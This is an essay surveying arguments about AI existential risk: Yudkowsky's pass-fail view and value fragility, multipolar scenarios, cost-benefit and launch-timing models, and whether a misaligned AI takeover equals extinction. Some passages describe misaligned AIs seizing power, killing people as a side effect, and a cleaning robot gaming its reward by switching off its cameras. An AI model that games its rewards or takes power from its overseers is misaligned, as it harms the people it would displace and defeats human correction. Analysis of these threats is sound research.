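Leaving out boredom is a different kind of error, because the machine might judge every ordinary situation as we would and still rate the endless loop as superb when it is nearly worthless. Because the machine searches for whatever scores highest, it will tend to find the situations it overrates most. Whether a slightly misaligned AI would ruin the future therefore depends less on how closely its values match ours today than on whether they still match in situations unlike any it has encountered.

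### Why success would solve so much else

Yudkowsky thought that building a "Friendly AI", his term for an AI with deliberately chosen, beneficial motives, would help with nearly every other problem. In his 2008 chapter, he therefore argued that AI should come before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI could help us with nanotechnology, while surviving nanotechnology would still leave us facing AI.

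Suppose that AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 10%, and that an aligned superintelligence would eliminate any later danger. We then have a 72% chance of surviving both if nanotechnology comes first, and an 80% chance if AI does. The other risks matter mostly because they might kill us before we build a superintelligence.

The first-mover effect also makes a small project look worthwhile. Yudkowsky contrasts local strategies, which a few determined people can carry out, with majoritarian ones, which require most people to go along. Political movements take decades and usually fail. He argued that if the first superintelligence decides everything, Friendly AI has to work in only one place and at one time. However, it has to work before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. A philanthropist who accepted this reasoning would reasonably fund a small group of mathematicians.

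In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that lasting changes smaller than an existential catastrophe might matter as much as preventing one. Yudkowsky replied that his model of the future was "just a pass-fail test". Passing meant building a stable, self-improving AI with the right kind of goals before some other event made that permanently impossible. He added that someone who thought Friendly AI was easy, or already in safe hands, should worry about something like nanotechnological warfare instead.

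He also denied that maxipok rests on astronomical waste alone, arguing that it comes from threshold effects in real problems. His examples were Parfit's point that killing the last thousand people is far worse than killing everyone else, the explosive growth of an unfriendly AI, and "satisficing indirect normativity".

Indirect normativity means giving a machine a procedure for working out what to value, whereas a direct approach would give it a finished list. This explains why he thought successes would be nearly perfect. If the procedure is good enough, the machine can find and fix the remaining mistakes by itself, so extra precision from the programmers adds little. A machine whose procedure falls below that threshold never recovers. The pass-fail view needs both this self-correction, which would bring successes close to the best possible outcome, and fragility, which would make failures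 worth almost nothing. The evidence for self-correction was no better than the evidence for fragility, since nobody had built a machine of either sort.

Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, wrote in the same discussion that if superintelligence is more or less inevitable, our effects on the far future must come almost entirely from our effects on how it develops. Someone had told him that the ripple effects of donating to the Against Malaria Foundation were more likely to improve the development of superintelligence than direct work on AI risk. He found this implausible but admitted that nobody understood ripple effects well.

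Muehlhauser originally wrote "a machine superintelligence singleton". When another commenter asked why there would be only one, he deleted the last word and said that his point held without it. I think it does, but the deletion considerably weakens the pass-fail view, because even if superintelligence is the main influence on the future, how good that future is could still vary by degrees. Beckstead raised this in his reply to Yudkowsky. He agreed that some important possibilities, such as extinction, have thresholds. But he thought that decentralised futures, with markets or democracies of many powerful agents, were also plausible, and that more continuous changes could matter a great deal in them.

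### What if the builders have bad intentions?

These writers knew that an AI could do exactly what its makers wanted and still ruin the future. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the AI doesn't work as its builders expect, from philosophical failure, in which they try to build the wrong thing and would help nobody even if they succeeded.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who sincerely believes in communism and builds an AI to implement it. He notes that the early communists were idealists who expected people to become happier. The programmer's mistake is giving the AI a means instead of an end, so it can't change course when it learns how communism turns out. Yudkowsky says the same of libertarianism or any other favourite system.

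Yudkowsky's example of technical failure is based on a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and take it as their basic motive. Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. It would behave well while it was weak, because it could only produce smiles by making people happy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, and Yudkowsky also separates the two in his own writing. Hibbard's complaint about the label is fair, but it doesn't remove the worry that a machine will learn a concept in one setting and misapply it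 in another.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave the most detailed early answer to philosophical failure. It proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B, so granting his request wouldn't give him what he wants. The proposed AI would correct this kind of mistake for everybody, on much harder questions. It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't.

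The proposal includes several protections against a few people imposing their values on everyone else. Programmers get no larger say than anyone else. The machine can replace its original procedure if humanity's extrapolated wishes favour a different one, so the programmers' initial choice doesn't bind people forever. Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The programmers may switch the machine off before the final launch, but they may not steer it. He allows them about three attempts, because choosing among three results gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future.

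To test these rules, Yudkowsky imagines that the programmers belong to al-Qaeda. They are cautious enough to know they might be wrong, so they ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless. Their best advice would be to extrapolate what he would want if he were wiser, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the same advice he would give the al-Qaeda programmers.

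The example works only for terrorists who already doubt themselves. He expected less thoughtful ones to fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, because they would fail at the technical problem before their politics made any difference. He thought well-meaning researchers with venture capital were much more likely to reach superintelligence first and would destroy the world just as thoroughly. He dismissed most arguments over what an AI should value as planning the victory party before the battle. On one mailing list, he started charging people $10 for 48 hours of speculation about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be.

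Even so, the 2004 essay includes a future in which people survive but everything important is lost. In that future, somebody solves the technical problems but thinks too little about values, and robots protect everyone from harm with no regard for liberty. Yudkowsky considered this improbable because people careless enough to choose such goals would also be too careless to make the machine work.

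His ranking of the dangers depends mostly on that inference, which becomes weaker as alignment becomes easier. If ordinary engineers can make an AI follow instructions, a dictator can hire them. The safeguards don't help in that case, because they are voluntary and a project that wants to rule the world won't adopt them. *Value is Fragile* makes the problem worse. If leaving out one value can make the future worthless, that should also be true for a human ruler's values, unless the ruler shares the missing value or would come to share it on reflection.

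Good intentions don't guarantee success either. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of humanity were selfish on reflection, they might allow the torture of innocent beings or deprive the other 20% of their say. He refused to build in a bill of rights to prevent this because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. Instead, he relied on the Last Judge to reject such an outcome.

### What fails if progress is gradual or widely shared?

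Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was the best-known early critic of the idea that one project would suddenly pull ahead. MIRI published his exchanges with Yudkowsky as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" means very rapid self-improvement. Since then, several companies have released competing systems that improve from one version to the next, rather than one project making a secret breakthrough. Those systems are neural networks, which Yudkowsky had singled out in 2008 as too opaque for Friendly AI. He feared that the field would be left with powerful techniques that nobody could make safe, and that fear looks more accurate today than his expectation that one project would suddenly pull ahead.

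Progress can be gradual and still leave one developer far ahead. Whether that developer could take control depends on how long its head start is compared with the time capability takes to double. If capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes them tens of millions of times as capable. So the record of the past decade counts against an obscure project leaping ahead early, but it can't rule out a decisive lead later, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. A singleton could also form after a slow start, through conquest, merger or treaty.

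Gradual progress weakens the demand to get everything right at the first attempt, because developers can study and correct the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky replies that the crucial change comes when an AI becomes too powerful to correct against its will, and that values which worked before that change may fail after it. A gradual path gives researchers many more intermediate cases to learn from, but none of them tests exactly that situation.

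The possibility that many actors will share power is a stronger objection to the pass-fail view. Suppose values are as fragile as Yudkowsky says, so that any part of the universe under flawed goals is worthless. If several powers divide the universe and those with good goals hold 30% of it, the future is worth 30% as much as the best possible one. If they hold 60%, it is worth twice as much. The future as a whole is all or nothing only if a single power controls it. If power is divided, anything that shifts resources from one group to another would matter, even if both groups survive.

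The result also depends on whether failures happen together. Suppose ten developers will have equal shares of the future, and each has a 50% chance of aligning its AI. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is about one in a thousand, and in most outcomes some succeed and others fail. If they all use the same method, and it works for all or for none, the probability that all ten fail is 50%. The expected share under good goals is 50% in both cases. Spreading AI among many companies protects against total failure only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

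Peaceful division isn't guaranteed either. One reckless actor might be able to destroy everyone. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that if no AI can stop the others, a fatal one will eventually appear, just as dealing cards from a deck eventually turns up the ace of clubs. If each new system has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 100 of them is 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%. Competition could also squeeze out everything people value, as in the "whimper" Bostrom described in 2002, unless the competitors coordinate or defence is so much easier than attack that each can safely ignore the pressure. A world of many actors can still end in near-total loss, but the remedy would include treaties, monitoring and defences in addition to well-designed goals.

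For the same reason, an aligned AI in a crowded world can't be counted on to remove the other risks. It could advise, invent vaccines and help to defend its users, but it couldn't stop another developer from releasing something dangerous. Yudkowsky accepts in his chapter that strategy should depend on the facts, and that it is enough for most AIs to be friendly if no single defector can cause a global catastrophe. He prepared for the first-mover case partly because he thought the technical work would still be useful if he was wrong. That is a good reason to study alignment under either assumption, but a much weaker reason to treat alignment as the only thing that matters. One can take AI takeover seriously without treating alignment that way.

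## Does concern about misalignment depend on cosmic value?

People can worry about misaligned AI because it threatens an enormous future or because it might kill them and their families. Both reasons support much of the same research, so it's hard to tell from the research alone which one motivates the people doing it. Bostrom's argument clearly persuaded some early supporters, but the danger to people already alive is enough to justify a good deal of alignment work. The two reasons have different implications for how long to wait for safer AI, and for how to judge futures in which everybody lives well but most of the universe goes unused.

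### What reasons did people give?

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) reported that "a number of people" in the effective altruism community accepted maxipok and cited Bostrom's argument as their primary justification. Many of them also thought the best charities to support were those working mainly on existential risk. Beckstead's example is a comment by Muehlhauser, but even this comment doesn't rely on future people alone, since Muehlhauser wrote that many people value "both current and future people" enough that, on reflection, they would put existential risk first.

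Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran its offshoot Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), he wrote that many people had cited the 2003 paper to him as a reason to work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. He saw no obvious flaw in its argument but gave it limited weight, because it relied on specific and largely speculative predictions about the distant future. He still believed that most of the good we do may come through its effects on later generations, and wrote that without this belief he would probably have favoured aid to the poor in developing countries.

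Karnofsky later became much more concerned about AI, and he mostly attributes the change to evidence that the risk was real. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalls that the people who introduced him to the subject in 2007 pointed him to Bostrom's argument and used it to present AI as an especially important cause. Most of the MIRI supporters he met argued that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. He rejected this reasoning, and so did MIRI. He also assumed that experts had strong objections to MIRI's views and hadn't bothered to publish them.

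After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the objections Karnofsky expected didn't appear. The critics he read didn't convince him, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", and friends in machine learning said many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference in early 2015 strengthened his new view. Doubt about the value of the future does not seem to have been his main obstacle before then, since he accepted for the sake of argument in January 2014 that far-future considerations dominate, according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*.

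In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky argued for making AI a major priority, using Open Philanthropy's three usual criteria: a problem's importance, how neglected it is, and whether money can help. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would, within 20 years, cause a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He worried about accidents, in which a capable system pursues badly specified goals, and about misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, which he thought could have permanent effects on the world. He added that if accidents proved easy to prevent, people could give more attention to misuse.

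*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a technical paper from the same year, deliberately avoids the largest stakes. It illustrates five research problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices. If designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, for example, it might switch off its cameras. The paper argues that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. An engineer could see why these problems needed solving without ever having considered the value of settling other galaxies.

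The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a broader case two years later, when he led Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. In *AI Governance*, a founding document of the field, Dafoe (2018) listed superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values as one of four sources of catastrophic risk. He put "robust totalitarianism" first, fearing that lie detection, autonomous weapons and pervasive sensors could shift power from the public to leaders and leave democracies open to capture. The other two were war between great powers and competition that gradually erodes whatever people care about, which closely resembles the "whimper" that had worried Bostrom in 2002.

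In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. Extinction is terrible on almost any moral view, so we can infer little about the signatories' moral views from their support.

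The title of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeals directly to readers' interest in staying alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says that they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty with no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Most people alive today might not live to benefit from it, so the far future probably still matters to Yudkowsky and Soares.

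The reasons given in these documents may differ from the ones that motivated the people who wrote them. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had commented on drafts of Beckstead's 2013 essay, so he knew the astronomical argument well, but the paper doesn't use it. Writers also choose arguments to suit their readers. Dafoe says he concentrates on extreme risks because he is addressing people who prioritise extreme stakes, including many effective altruists.

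The growth of AI safety may also have depended on Bostrom's argument, even if the later case for it did not. The argument helped persuade some early supporters, who took the subject to Karnofsky, and he credits their community with much of the attention AI safety eventually received. Others might have raised the alarm once AI systems became more capable, though we can't know. The documents show, however, that informed people could take misalignment seriously while doubting the astronomical figures.

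### How far do present lives take the argument?

The researcher Carl Shulman makes a case for reducing existential risk that leaves out future generations. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, the starting point is that US government agencies are willing to spend about $4 million to save one American life. The United States has about 330 million people, so by that standard the death of all of them would be a loss of roughly $1.3 quadrillion. Suppose that the risk of extinction this century is one in six, as Ord estimated, and that a programme could reduce it by a hundredth of its size. The programme would be worth

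$1.3 quadrillion × 1/6 × 1/100 ≈ $2.2 trillion.

This sum counts only people now alive in the United States, and it doesn't depend on simulated minds or space travel. But it assumes that the risk is large. If the risk were one in 6,000, the same proportional reduction would be worth $2.2 billion, and a government would have to examine much more carefully whether the programme worked.

In their chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do. They think a democratic government shouldn't base its policy on the longtermist argument, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. According to the forum version of the chapter, a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk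 by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. It would leave out some "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people now but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges to help civilisation recover after a disaster.

An economics paper, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The economists Hall, Jones and Klenow had earlier estimated that if the virus would kill 0.44% of the population, society would be willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid those deaths. Many estimates of the danger from AI are far higher than 0.44%. But the paper also finds cases in which spending on AI risk isn't worthwhile, mainly when the risk is low and the methods of reducing it are ineffective.

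A philanthropist faces a harder test than a government does. Suppose $1 billion of alignment research would reduce the risk of everyone's death by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each. A US agency would consider this an excellent bargain, but a donor who could save a life for $5,000 through a health charity would save 25 times as many lives there. The research would match the health charity only if it reduced the risk by 25 in a million.

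Counting future people changes that comparison. On Bostrom's more modest estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth, the same research would cost ten cents per life. Present lives can therefore make AI safety a good use of public money, and even the best use of a donor's money if the risk is high and the work effective. Counting cosmic value makes it the best use even when the work has only a tiny effect.

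### When does safety stop being worth the wait?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. At the end of his 2003 paper, Bostrom considered what utilitarians with this view should do. If nobody alive will survive long enough to benefit from settling space, each living person would lose an average of about 40 years of life to extinction. He thought this loss was comparable to ongoing tragedies such as poverty and disease, so existential risk would be a very important concern but wouldn't dominate all the others.

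The answer changes if some people alive today might live to enjoy an advanced civilisation. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below about 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. Such people might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. If the value of extra life doesn't fall off sharply, even a 1% chance is worth an astronomical amount to them. They could miss out because of a catastrophe, or because they die of old age while others wait for a safer design. Total utilitarians should almost always choose safety over speed, but the person-affecting view requires balancing the two.

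Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that balance in detail. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since some 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

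(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on success giving people very long lives. If they would live only 60 more years instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Most people don't value life that way, and Bostrom notes that few would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. He allows for this with a standard formula from health economics, which values each additional year less than the one before. With the setting he treats as typical, the threshold falls only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

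A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting while the technology becomes safer. Bostrom's next model includes it, and its solution implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate, one in 40, m₁ is the yearly death rate after a success, one in 1,400, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If the work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.22 and the formula gives a risk of 10%. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of the population would die during that year. Reducing the risk from 50% to 10% takes about seven years.

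Slow progress on safety makes waiting less attractive. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of 69%, so on these assumptions people should accept a 50% risk of extinction rather than wait. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the work is soon finished. Bostrom finds long delays worthwhile mainly when the initial risk is very high and progress is moderate.

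Total utilitarians who agreed with every factual assumption in this model would still reject its recommendation. In the case where the risk has fallen to 10%, waiting another ten years would reduce it to about 1%. In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, each percentage point of risk reduction is worth more than 10 million years of delay, so total utilitarians should wait. Someone who cares only about people alive now should not. Both want aligned AI and would pay for research to achieve it, but they disagree about whether to accept a 10% chance of killing everyone.

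In later versions of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research becomes much more productive once people can study the actual system. He often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch.

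He warns that an attempt to pause could go wrong, for instance by requiring a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In the forum introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the question impersonally but might never do so. The 97% therefore can't be taken as his considered view of how much risk humanity should run.

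Many people who want to stay alive will still oppose rushing AI development. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, interprets Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring speed and calls acceleration abhorrent now. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model makes older people more willing to gamble, other things being equal, but people also disagree about how dangerous AI is and may care about grandchildren who have longer to live.

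The same trade-off matters for the people who decide when to deploy AI. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. With better safety techniques, a selfish developer might then launch a system that had previously seemed too dangerous, so spreading the techniques wouldn't always lower the total risk.

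### How much is one safe century worth?

Thorstad bases his objection to the cosmic case on a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski originally developed. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth 4v. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, would make this century certain to go ahead, which is worth v, and everything after it would still be worth 4v. The total would rise from 4v to 5v, a gain of one century's value. If r is 2%, the total would rise from 49v to 50v, which is the same gain. A higher risk means there is more to remove now, but also that humanity probably won't last long afterwards, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

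Even a permanent reduction in risk has limited value if substantial risk remains. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% in every century would raise the value of the future from 4v to 9v, where v is the value of one century. That is an excellent result, but far below the value of 10 million centuries. Thorstad also considers a future in which later centuries are better than earlier ones. At a risk of about 20% per century, he finds that a 10% reduction in total risk is then worth between 0.5 and 4.5 times the value of the present century.

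These results create a problem for supporters of the astronomical argument, who often stress how high existential risk is to show that reducing it is urgent. They need a "time of perils" to recover the astronomical value. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. The later centuries are then worth 999v if we reach them, so the whole future is worth 800v. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000v, a gain equal to the value of 200 centuries. Someone who gave this scenario only a 10% chance, and otherwise expected a 20% risk in every century, would still value removing this century's risk at about 21v.

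One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting such a drop is the settlement of other planets. This would protect humanity from an asteroid, but Thorstad thinks it would do little to stop a misaligned AI or an engineered pandemic. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this the best of the arguments, but replies that new technology causes the worst risks and that more spending may not be enough to control them.

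In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single power that can manage every other risk. In the discussion of the paper's summary, a commenter called Larks objected that this is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. titotal replied that a godlike aligned AI that fixes everything forever is a severely unproven hypothesis. Wei Dai argued that a technologically mature civilisation would face no surprises from new inventions and could build defences against every known danger. He thought the risk could then stay at 10% per century only if some threat had no practical defence, and he put the chance of such a threat at perhaps 20%.

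Wei Dai's argument is fairly persuasive about risks from new inventions. It is less reassuring about risks from people, because the defence he describes includes surveillance, which could also help a tyrant stay in power. The risk from AI may also persist after one success if people have to keep controlling machines more capable than themselves. A large drop in risk therefore seems quite possible, but its size is very uncertain, and so is the value of a safe century. For expected survival to approach a billion years, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

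If Thorstad is right about the later risk, the argument from cosmic value loses most of its force, but the argument from present lives is unaffected, because one century of value includes the lives of everyone now alive. Thorstad accepts that existential risk may be worth working on as one of several competing priorities, and cost-benefit analysis supports roughly the same conclusion.

### What does a concern for present people leave out?

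If only present people count, extinction is a disaster because it kills them, and tyranny is a disaster if they have to live under it. Dafoe's fear of AI-enabled totalitarianism therefore still matters if such a regime could arise within a few decades, and it would matter even more if medicine let the regime's subjects live for 1,400 years.

A tyranny that began in 300 years would be harder to condemn on the strict person-affecting view. Bostrom explains in a note to the 2003 paper that almost anything that significantly affects the distant future also changes which people are born, because different sperm fertilise different eggs. The tyranny's subjects would not have existed if history had gone differently. If their lives were still worth living, the tyranny would be no worse for any of them than never being born, and on this view we would generally have no moral reason to prevent it.

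Counting lives also makes some AI takeovers look acceptable. Bostrom noted in 2026 that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, the tolerable chance of misalignment could then be as high as 100%, because his model measures the length and quality of present people's lives. Anyone who cares about present people's freedom would have to count it as part of quality of life, and might then reach a very different answer.

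Someone who worried about AI only for the sake of people alive today would have little reason to prevent a mediocre future. Suppose that AI gives everyone alive 1,400 happy years, after which civilisation settles permanently into a state worth 5% of the best it could have achieved. Present people lose nothing, so this person could consider the transition a complete success. By the standard of cosmic value, however, 95% of the future's potential value is lost, which is nearly as bad as extinction.

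Some of that concern returns if people alive now could live for billions of years, as Bostrom imagined in 2003, because they would have to live in the mediocre future themselves. Many people also care about what happens after they die. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists should try to raise the public's willingness to pay for humanity's long-term prospects, and that governments should then fund whatever the public will support.

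People can care about the distant future without counting potential lives as Bostrom did. Beckstead (2014) said in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the long-run case doesn't need the assumption that creating a life is as good as saving one. Elsewhere, Beckstead notes that a lasting change in humanity's development can matter without changing the number of people. If two futures contain equally many people and life in one is twice as good, most of us would prefer that one, even though different people would live in each. That preference is enough to make a permanently mediocre future a serious loss.

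## Is a misaligned AI takeover the same loss as extinction?

An AI that killed everyone on Earth would not end Earth-originating intelligent life, because the AI would itself be such life. It could settle other star systems and run a civilisation for billions of years. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers this outcome only if the AI's civilisation would waste most of the future's potential. The claim that it would is open to dispute, though many writers on AI risk take it for granted.

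In 2025 MacAskill proposed two terms to keep the cases apart. Human extinction means that no humans or descendants of humans remain, including any whose minds run on computers. Total extinction means that no Earth-originating intelligent life remains at all. The first doesn't imply the second, since AIs could carry on without us, or another species could evolve higher intelligence and build its own civilisation. (He suggests *Gorilla sapiens*.)

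MacAskill was responding to a debate on the EA Forum about whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. The organisers had defined "our" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He pointed out that, under this definition, most alignment work counts as improving the future. A voter who thought nothing mattered more than stopping a superintelligence from killing every human would therefore have to vote against prioritising extinction prevention.

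Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on the definition of extinction. One participant in the debate put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, because they found it hard to imagine an AI disaster that left no AIs behind. Another put it at about 90%, because they thought the surviving machines would probably be neither alive nor morally important. The two may have expected much the same events. Public estimates of "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, also use different definitions. Some people mean literal human extinction and others include wider disasters, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

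In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi consider a rule, "Max-PS", which tells altruists to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. The rule would suit someone who thinks that no other change has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that it would not lead anyone to work on alignment, because a civilisation run by our AIs is still one that humans originated. Ord, by contrast, ranked misaligned AI as the highest priority in *The Precipice*.

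Suppose there is a 10% chance of a misaligned takeover, and that after a takeover there is a 1% chance that the AIs destroy themselves too. Preventing every takeover would then reduce the risk of total extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Under the rule, a programme that removed a 0.2% risk of a pandemic ending all intelligent life would do twice as well. The rule could even favour building a misaligned AI as insurance, since the AI could survive a pandemic that killed all humans. Rejecting that idea for the sake of the far future requires comparing the quality of surviving civilisations, and the long-run case for alignment depends on the result of that comparison.

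### Would anyone survive a takeover?

Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025) that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, literal human extinction is about 25% likely. He puts the expected death toll at about half of the people then alive.

The largest threat in his account is industrial growth. AIs that didn't care about us might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for material. But he thinks sparing us would probably slow their expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. A very weak preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough. The AIs could acquire one in training, or they could have a reason to trade with aliens who care about us. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a weak motive at about 85%, and the chance that it fails to protect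 us anyway at about 20%, for example because rival AIs are racing each other and can't risk the delay. That leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, that a weak motive exists and is enough. Such a motive wouldn't protect people whom the AIs killed to win or keep power.

A commenter on the post put the chance that the AIs would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that teaching an AI to care about actual humans would take most of the work of aligning it, and that an effort that successful would probably have prevented the takeover. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, also disagrees with Greenblatt and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so the AIs' industrial activity could kill them as a mere side effect only if the AIs had first disempowered them almost immediately. MacAskill is more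 hopeful than either critic and puts the chance that our species survives beyond 2100 after losing control at more than 50%, perhaps 80%.

Little could matter more to people alive at the time than who is right about this, but it matters much less for the value of the far future. Greenblatt thinks that moving the probability of extinction from 10% to 90% shouldn't change most people's plans by much, because the AIs would decide what happens to the rest of the universe whether or not humans survived.

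### How good would an AI's civilisation be?

If Yudkowsky is right that values are fragile, a future controlled by misaligned AI would almost certainly have no value. His colleague Soares expects much the same, though he considers a wider range of outcomes. In 2022 he sorted possible futures into seven classes, from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", with two "meh" classes in the middle, one with conscious beings and one without. He wrote that he expects AI to produce a "valueless wasteland" by default.

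Like Yudkowsky, Soares would welcome a future full of minds very unlike ours. He is pessimistic partly because he thinks humans acquired consciousness through a fairly accidental evolutionary path. To show that a process can be powerful without experiencing anything, he imagines a time machine that outputs random actions and resets the universe unless a chosen result occurs. If that result is a universe full of paperclips, the one history that isn't reset will contain machines that build paperclips and defend themselves against interference, even though nothing in the time machine thinks or feels.

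The time machine shows that intelligence of this kind is possible without consciousness, but it gives little evidence of how likely that is in a system that learns, plans and keeps a model of itself, as any real AI would. Soares applies the same doubt to biological aliens. He gives a 25–33% chance (odds of between 1:2 and 1:3) that many advanced alien species are sentient, and about a one-in-four chance that his ideas on the subject contain huge mistakes. Even so, he guesses that giving the universe to a random evolved species, and letting it do what it would want on reflection, would be much better than leaving it empty.

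Christiano took more seriously the idea that AI successors could be valuable. In 2018, he called an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must produce at least 90% as much value as an aligned AI would. He argued that some unaligned AIs would meet this standard, and that working out which ones was perhaps the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

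Christiano's main argument appeals to the golden rule. Most people would feel uneasy about wrecking the prospects of a civilisation on another planet for our own benefit. Suppose we built an AI by simulating evolution until it produced an alien civilisation, and gave that civilisation control. If its values came from the same range of possibilities as ours, it's hard to see why the universe would be much worse off. Christiano admitted that this is a hopeless way to build an AI. The example supports the narrower claim that a good successor needn't share our values in detail, but it leaves open whether the AIs that companies build would be good successors.

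He also separated two questions that sympathetic people easily confuse: whether an AI's own welfare matters, and whether the world it wants would be a good one. An AI could suffer when we mistreat it and still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. He wrote that comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate as comparing them to children, as optimists tend to do, and gave the example of an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit. When he forced himself to guess, he estimated that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the expected value we lose by building them, though he said further thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%. He still much preferred alignment, because an aligned AI leaves us free to keep thinking before we do anything irreversible.

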